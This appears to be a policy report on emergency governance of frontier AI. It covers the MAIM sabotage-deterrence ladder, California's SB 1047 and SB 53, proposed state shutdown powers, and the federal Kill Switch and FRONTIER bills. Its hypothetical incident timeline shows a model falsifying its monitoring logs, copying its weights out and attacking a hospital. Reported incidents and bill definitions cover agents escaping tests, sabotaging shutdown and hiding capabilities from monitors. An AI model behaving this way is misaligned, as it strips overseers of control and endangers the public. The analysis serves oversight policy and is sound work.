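The nuclear model's reliance on notification is a greater weakness for AI than for reactors. In 1986 workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, and a country that hides a nuclear release can expect its neighbours to find it. But a company's internal model can improve tenfold without leaving a trace abroad, so a duty to notify would depend almost entirely on the honesty of the company and its government. Other governments would then lack the data that, as Gomez stressed, any international trigger needs.

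The European Union has gone furthest in making companies disclose this kind of information across borders. Its code of practice asks developers to define tiers of risk by measurable abilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might pass the highest one. Those estimates could give officials months of warning before a capability gain, though companies may forecast badly. The code also gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models who don't sign must show by other means that they meet the EU's binding rules.

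### Agreeing before a crisis or after one

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much more than this in advance, because the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights. They expect real progress only after a crisis, as happened with nuclear safety after Chernobyl and banking rules after 2008. Chatham House adds that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and forums but rarely create new ones.

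Its main recommendation is therefore to draft agreements now and keep them ready. The precedent is a US-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The draft was ready years before enough countries supported it, so when support grew, states could adopt the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly in 2016. For AI, governments would settle the scope and main obligations of an agreement and leave enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty until they were ready to bring it into force.

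This makes drafting easier but postpones the questions most likely to cause a dispute. An official facing an escaped model would need to know that night whether another country would shut down a server, and an agreement without enforcement terms wouldn't settle that. The method suits rules for the years after a crisis much better than rules for its first days. It also assumes that the crisis would leave governments able to negotiate, which may not be true in the worst cases of loss of control.

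Others object to waiting. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, September 2026) points to nuclear weapons and infectious disease as global risks that governments have managed to govern. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, NUS, July 2026) proposes an international AI agency that a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies could start without a universal treaty. Chesterman and Hall think the main conflict is between governments and private companies more than between China and the West. Their coalition could begin sooner than a UN system, but without the countries where the leading companies operate, it could do research and issue warnings but not stop anything.

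Chatham House's proposal for joint response teams needs the least new agreement. Experts from allied countries' AI institutes would diagnose an incident and help contain it, as international medical teams do during outbreaks. The institutes already test models together, and some have agreements with AI companies. China would probably stay outside such a team, so the team would still need another way to contact Beijing, such as the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

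## The deterrence ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy"

Domestic powers and international agreements do little to stop a dangerous project in a rival country that won't cooperate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring such projects by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The strategy's other two parts are keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and strengthening America's AI industry.

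### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could gain overwhelming military power. If the state lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. They conclude that rivals would sabotage such a project before it finished, and that governments expecting this would hesitate to start one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply.

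The main trigger in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing their successors. Such a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If American research then became ten times faster while Chinese research continued at the same pace, the next six months would add about four and a half years to that gap.

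The response has five rungs:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out how far the project has come.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Agents or hackers secretly disrupt it, for example by degrading a training run.
3. **Open cyberattack.** The attacker disables systems without hiding the attack.
4. **Physical strikes.** The attacker destroys data centers or other AI infrastructure, as a last resort against the project itself.
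5. **Broader hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether milder measures are enough.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, later explained why they expect the threat to hold. They write that frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a company so much time and money that it would fall behind. They conclude that each side can disrupt the other's project and neither gains much by racing.

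The strategy also includes measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would explain their ladders to one another, discuss which projects they would attack, build data centers away from cities, and avoid hardening them in ways that looked like preparing for a race. Eventually they might accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest version needs no treaty and has to work only for some years, until states can verify each other's behavior.

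### The argument as three premises

In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reduced the argument to three premises. He assumed that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, though the roles could be reversed. His estimates were:

1. China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
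3. If both hold, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities, which are one analyst's judgments, gives about 25%. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks take place, but a perfectly successful threat would stop the United States from racing before China attacked anything. The 25% is therefore closer to the chance that attacks happen and work than to the chance that deterrence succeeds.

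The deterrence ladder also depends on four practical questions that critics have examined more closely: whether China could detect the trigger, how long sabotage would delay a project, whether threats to escalate are believable, and whether the arrangement would push one side to strike first.

### Seeing the trigger

Progress toward fully automated research is gradual. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, describes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) how a developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write software may also be good at AI research, and developers can add abilities after training in ways they didn't foresee. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this from a distance.

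Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that spies may watch the wrong things. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies had on comparable systems, and senior US policymakers said it surprised them. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing to superintelligence.

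Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. No rival knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and none has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react.

The comparison with the power grid answers only part of the objection. A blackout is obvious, so the uncertainty is about how Washington would respond. With a recursion, the other government may not know that anything has happened. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, since a government would need the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fear of an uncontrolled race would give both sides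 a reason to accept inspections. That might be true if both governments were afraid enough, but it doesn't explain how they would get through the period before inspections begin.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier models. Large data centers are easier to detect than the work inside them, and under a general limit nobody would have to guess what the chips were for. But DeepSeek's example is a problem for this approach too, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous project needs. MIRI accepts that its approach would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

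### How long sabotage would last

Developers keep earlier versions of a model during training and track its performance closely, so a company that noticed tampering could restore an undamaged one. MIRI doubts that attacks on hardware would do much better. It estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI draws on, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

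Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the strategy can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose a less risky route to better AI. A delay could also be enough if the danger comes from the gap between countries. For example, if China is six months behind, sabotage that delays an American project by six months would let China catch up.

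This works only if the sabotage is one-sided. If each country delays the other by six months, the gap stays the same. Both sides would get more time to make AI safe or to negotiate, which may be valuable, but the country that is behind would be no safer from domination than before.

Sabotage might do more lasting harm by destroying trust. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to use the model, even if engineers found nothing wrong with it.

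### Whether anyone would believe the threat

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which RAND published in the same month as the strategy, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat might not deter a rival. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and is attacked, so it might as well try. The two losses aren't quite equal, though, because a company that stops its most dangerous research can keep its data centers and sell other services, which it couldn't do after a missile strike.

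MIRI reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial means convincing a rival that its project will fail, and deterrence by punishment means threatening it with harm elsewhere. If sabotage only causes delay, denial is weak, and deterrence would have to rely on the threat of broader hostilities, the most dangerous rung.

A government that climbed the ladder would also have to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that accepting American superintelligence was less risky than attacking an American data center. This weakens the power grid comparison, because uncertainty about Washington's response could protect an American AI project just as it protects the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja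 expect attitudes to change as governments come to see a race to superintelligence as an act of aggression, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The two sides also disagree about whether physical strikes could work. The RAND critics say neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier data centers are vulnerable to conventional attack because they are so hard to put underground. The two sides may be describing different tasks. Stopping one recursion could require hitting only the sites that run it, while keeping a whole country from trying again would require much more.

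### Pressure to strike first

Under mutual assured destruction, each side could wait, because its weapons would survive an attack and it could still retaliate. Waiting is dangerous under MAIM because a rival that finished its project might be able to prevent any later attack. Arnold describes how this could lead both sides to strike early, each worried that the other was about to sabotage its project.

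Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be 20 times as bad as the conflict an attack would cause. If it also believes the attack would work, a simple comparison of expected harm favors attacking once the chance of a rival breakthrough exceeds 5%. An intelligence agency with poor information could easily report a chance that high.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, that governments would fear one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that discussing a ladder in advance is better than improvising attacks. They are probably right about the fear, but they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defense. Attackers would then face milder consequences, so officials would need less evidence to justify an attack.

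The stabilizing measures also conflict with other parts of emergency planning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a project's security must be good enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage its work. Wasil and colleagues want the most dangerous models in secure data centers with no outside connection, which would shut out rival governments as well. If companies became very good at stopping hackers, rivals could threaten their projects only with missiles, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise favors deterrence, calls that situation dangerously unstable.

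Two of the three RAND critics have since helped design alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI, and prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He would disperse and protect data centers, the opposite of what MAIM requires. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise rely on resilience and do not try to slow AI down.

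His plan depends on AI improving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one country control. If he is right, neither government would have much reason for a preventive attack. If a recursion produced a sudden jump, promises and backup systems might not reassure the country that was behind, though they would still help it cope with ordinary cyberattacks.

### Authority and access to policymakers

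The domestic plans all have trouble identifying a law that would let officials stop a training run. MAIM's lower rungs avoid this problem for foreign projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber forces already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. The United States could thus prepare to sabotage a recursion in Shanghai under existing powers, while officials might have no clear authority to stop the same work in San Francisco. A missile strike, however, could start a war and raise the question of whether the president needs approval from Congress.

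The advantage also disappears when the United States is the country that has to back down. Private companies run its leading AI projects, and Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China begins attacking them. To honor an agreement to slow down, the government would need a way to make those companies comply, such as a halt order. A strategy that begins without new law could therefore end up depending on the domestic powers that other planners want Congress to create.

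*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, promoted the strategy to the public by describing a scenario in which Beijing overtakes American companies and comes close to AI that improves itself. Hendrycks also explained MAIM to national security specialists in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organization, took the proposal to the White House when the administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* lists the group's requests, which on deterrence included better intelligence on foreign frontier AI and offensive cyber capabilities that could make the threat believable. The submission does not show that officials agreed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many analysts in the US national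 security establishment understand the reasoning behind MAIM, but they name none. Mazarr's impression in early 2026 was that American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, and that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual.

The Action Fund also asked for stronger reporting requirements for American developers so that the government could see emerging capabilities and risks. Because the Trump administration had revoked the Biden order, these requirements would have created new obligations for companies.

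## California's shutdown requirement and incident reporting law

California has required frontier developers to report safety incidents since January 2026. In 2024 its legislature passed a stronger bill that would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies, he asked state officials how to bring the shutdown requirement back.

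### The 2024 bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the cost thresholds would have risen only with inflation. A developer who trained an equally capable model for $90 million would have fallen outside the bill.

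Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping training and turning off the model and all derivatives under the developer's control, such as copies and modified versions. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol stating when it would carry out a shutdown, follow that protocol, and publish a redacted version. Each developer would therefore have set its own conditions for a shutdown and been legally bound by them.

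The bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety in the state. An ambulance service that used the model to dispatch crews would probably count, and a shop that used it for bookkeeping would not. The bill gave no rule for weighing the disruption against the danger.

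Cloud companies and others operating a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second would also have had to be able to shut down the computing of any customer who used enough to train a covered model. A cluster that fast could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The ability to shut customers down would have been a backup if a developer refused to act or lost control of its own systems.

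The attorney general could sue developers who broke the law. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximum would be $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, but no official could order a shutdown without going to court.

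### Objections, amendments and the veto

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticized the bill, and its opponents complained of "technically infeasible requirements" (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). Critics also feared that it would crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. A duty to shut down every copy would have made it impossible to publish a covered model's weights, because developers can't recall them. But the limit also meant that a shutdown would do little once a dangerous model's weights were public. The open-source objection is much stronger against two other provisions. The bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause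 or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. A developer's tests also had to assess the risk of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

A shutdown could also harm people who depend on the model. The shutdown provisions did not require companies to notify users or provide a substitute service, and the infrastructure clause would have left most businesses unprotected. A company might hesitate to shut down a product its customers needed, or shut it down too readily to avoid a penalty. This is a good argument for adding milder steps, such as turning off one feature or cutting off one group of users, but not for giving up the ability to stop the whole model. Companies could have included milder steps in their protocols, though the bill did not require them to.

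Legislators amended the bill several times. An earlier version contained a "limited duty exemption" for models whose developers could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. A California State Assembly committee proposed removing it. The committee also proposed a Board of Frontier Models to oversee a new regulatory division, and the final bill kept the board but not the division. After the last changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to a news report reproduced in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

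Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". His veto message objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Training cost is a poor measure of danger, but the law he signed a year later also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this objection doesn't explain why he accepted one and rejected the other. The bill and the law differ more in what they require of companies.

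After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts co-led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Jackson notes that it did not mention a kill switch. The legislature then passed SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

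### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the law calls large frontier developers, must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

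All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

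"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

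Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not qualify. A sudden improvement in a model's abilities, however large, would not qualify either. The law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that also covers a theft of weights that damages property.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports. It or the attorney general may pass them on to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, after considering any risk to trade secrets and security.

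SB 53 gives the state no power to halt a model after receiving a report, and it doesn't require developers to be able to halt one. The closest thing to a shutdown duty would be a large developer's promise, in its own framework, to shut a model down in certain conditions. Breaking that promise would violate the law and carry a penalty of at most $1 million. The company could remove the promise if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

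A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Shutdown | Developers and large computing clusters must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, including theft or escape of weights | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm |
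| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services; another authority in urgent cases |
| Largest penalty | 30% of the cost of training computing | $1 million per violation |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same deadline as SB 1047. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws similar to California's.

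### An incident under SB 53, hour by hour

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model to write software, and an engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying the logs the company uses to monitor it.

- **Hour 0.** The fourth kind of incident may apply, because nobody was testing the model for deception. The company still has to decide whether the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides that it doesn't, the company has no duty to report.
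- **Hour 6.** Engineers find that the model has copied its weights to rented servers. This isn't reportable by itself because nobody has been hurt, but it makes the higher risk difficult to deny. At hour 12 the company's lawyers conclude that the incident qualifies, and the company counts its 15 days from then.
- **Hour 30.** The company learns that the copy is attacking a hospital's network and that ambulances are being diverted. It now has until hour 54 to tell an appropriate authority, and it calls the police.
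- **Hour 54.** The police know about the attack and can investigate it under other laws. SB 53 doesn't let them order the company to stop the original model or tell the cloud provider to turn off the copy.
- **Hour 72.** A patient dies because of the delay in treatment. The incident now clearly counts as a loss of control causing death.
- **Hour 372.** The company's 15 days run out, and it files its report with the Office of Emergency Services. The form asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't ask whether the model is still running. The law sets no deadline for the office to review the report or pass it on.

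The state's emergency office could thus receive the report two weeks after the attack on the hospital. A legal deadline matters most for companies that would rather not report, since a responsible company would probably call much sooner. The police might also alert the office themselves.

SB 1047 would have informed the state much sooner. It listed the escape of weights as a reportable incident and gave developers 72 hours to report, starting when they had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. The attorney general would have known by about hour 78. The company would also have had to be able to shut down the original model, but the copy was outside its control. The bill's rule for cloud companies covered only customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model. Running a copy takes far less, so the attack on the hospital might have continued even under this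 stronger bill.

### The first year of SB 53

The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce anonymized summaries until 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), private citizens can't sue a company for breaking the reporting rules.

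On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His office had subpoenaed the company on September 30. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

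This suggests that companies know about many more incidents than the public does. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, unless the incident also falls into another category. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

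Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could go much further than anything SB 53 allows, but the state filed the suit almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which is far too slow for an emergency.

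Newsom had already asked for changes to the law. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, he gave state agencies until November 16 to make recommendations on four measures:

- placing independent evaluators inside large developers' labs;
- having independent organizations verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
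- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those that companies had recently reported.

Some of these had been in the bill Newsom vetoed, according to CalMatters. His order also sped up two laws he had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The state must publish its certification criteria by May 2027 and complete the first requirements of the auditor law by December 2027.

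### The November proposals

The proposals in the resulting report would give the state more power over a dangerous model than SB 1047 would have. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces that developers would need verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would have required such plans but would not have let the state order a shutdown.

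Officials could issue the order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. thezvi's summary of the Center for AI Policy's model bill mentions no such limits on its emergency orders.

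The shutdown power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Al Bayan reports that it also covers cases where the company cannot. Companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. In the hospital example, the cloud provider's cooperation would help only if someone could find the copy.

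The quality of the evidence would depend heavily on the evaluators. Rif Saurous of the AI testing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies and calls for a power to revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

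For rapid capability gain, the more important proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's announcement describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". A company could easily avoid that trigger by having a person approve each step while AI did nearly all the work. The proposed disclosure of computing power spent on automated research would be a better basis for a cap, because officials could see an increase while people were still involved. They would still have to decide what level was dangerous and account for methods that need less computing power.

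California is unusually well placed to enforce rules like these because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to Newsom's order. The proposals have no legal force until the legislature acts. Members can introduce bills from December 7, and Al Bayan reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law. Congress could override state rules, however. A proposed ballot initiative would go further than the recommendations. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, it would create a state commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a company's AI capabilities.

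## Shutdown and suspension powers in bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law that clearly lets a federal official stop a frontier model. On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would create this power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after something goes wrong, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model because of what it might do. Other bills range from mandatory reporting to a ban on superintelligence.

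In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for federal control of frontier models, aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Developers of the largest models would have needed a license before releasing them. The senators left open whether an existing agency, a new one or a coordinating body would issue the licenses. Congress did not enact the framework.

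### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service.
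- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test may leave a gap. If "such technology" means one system, a model that went on sale in January would have no earlier revenue, and the government couldn't order its shutdown until the following year. A model that a company used only for its own research would also fall outside the bill. If the phrase means all the company's systems of that size, the leading developers would qualify at once. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so officials could close the gap themselves.

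Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup, but would not have to adopt them. It would have 90 days to write its first rule. Egan and colleagues put the usual time for a federal rule at two to three years.

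The bill doesn't mention stopping a training run, which California's vetoed SB 1047 expressly included in a full shutdown. The Secretary could order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident and might argue that this includes stopping training, though a company would probably contest that.

An order has to follow a "covered incident", and companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

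1. A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

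Only the second kind requires harm, whereas three of the four kinds in California's SB 53 do. The bill's fourth kind is so broad that, read literally, it could include a coding system that deletes a company's database against instructions. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. That probably leaves out the July breach at Hugging Face, which Broadband Breakfast points out began inside a test. The exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves in a sealed environment, because developers run such tests to find bad behavior, but much less sense once the model has left that environment.

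A sudden improvement in a model's abilities isn't a covered incident on its own either. The tenfold research acceleration in Wasil and colleagues' scenario would qualify only if the model also hid something, resisted its developers or pursued a goal of its own.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify affected users where practicable. CISA would check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

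The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. The Center for AI Policy's model bill included much wider powers but limited a presidential emergency to a year unless Congress extended it.

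Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue for a company that only just met the revenue test. Companies would have 30 days to correct trivial violations and technical defects without penalty.

### Reports and licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

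The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is closer to a complete regulatory system. Like SB 53, it starts with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Obligations then increase with a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years:

| Developer | Size | Main obligations |
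|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor and register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing review by a licensed assessor |

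A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is a serious weakness in a bill meant to keep up with rapid improvement in AI. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with a tenth of that computing, its developer would be exempt until Congress changed the law.

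Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. However, it doesn't define loss of control, so companies could disagree with the government about what to report. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too.

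The licensed assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would report to the under secretary at least every six months. They would have access to unredacted company records and would examine models used only inside a company, where rapid capability gain would probably begin. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the assessor would have seven days to submit a new report. An assessor that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

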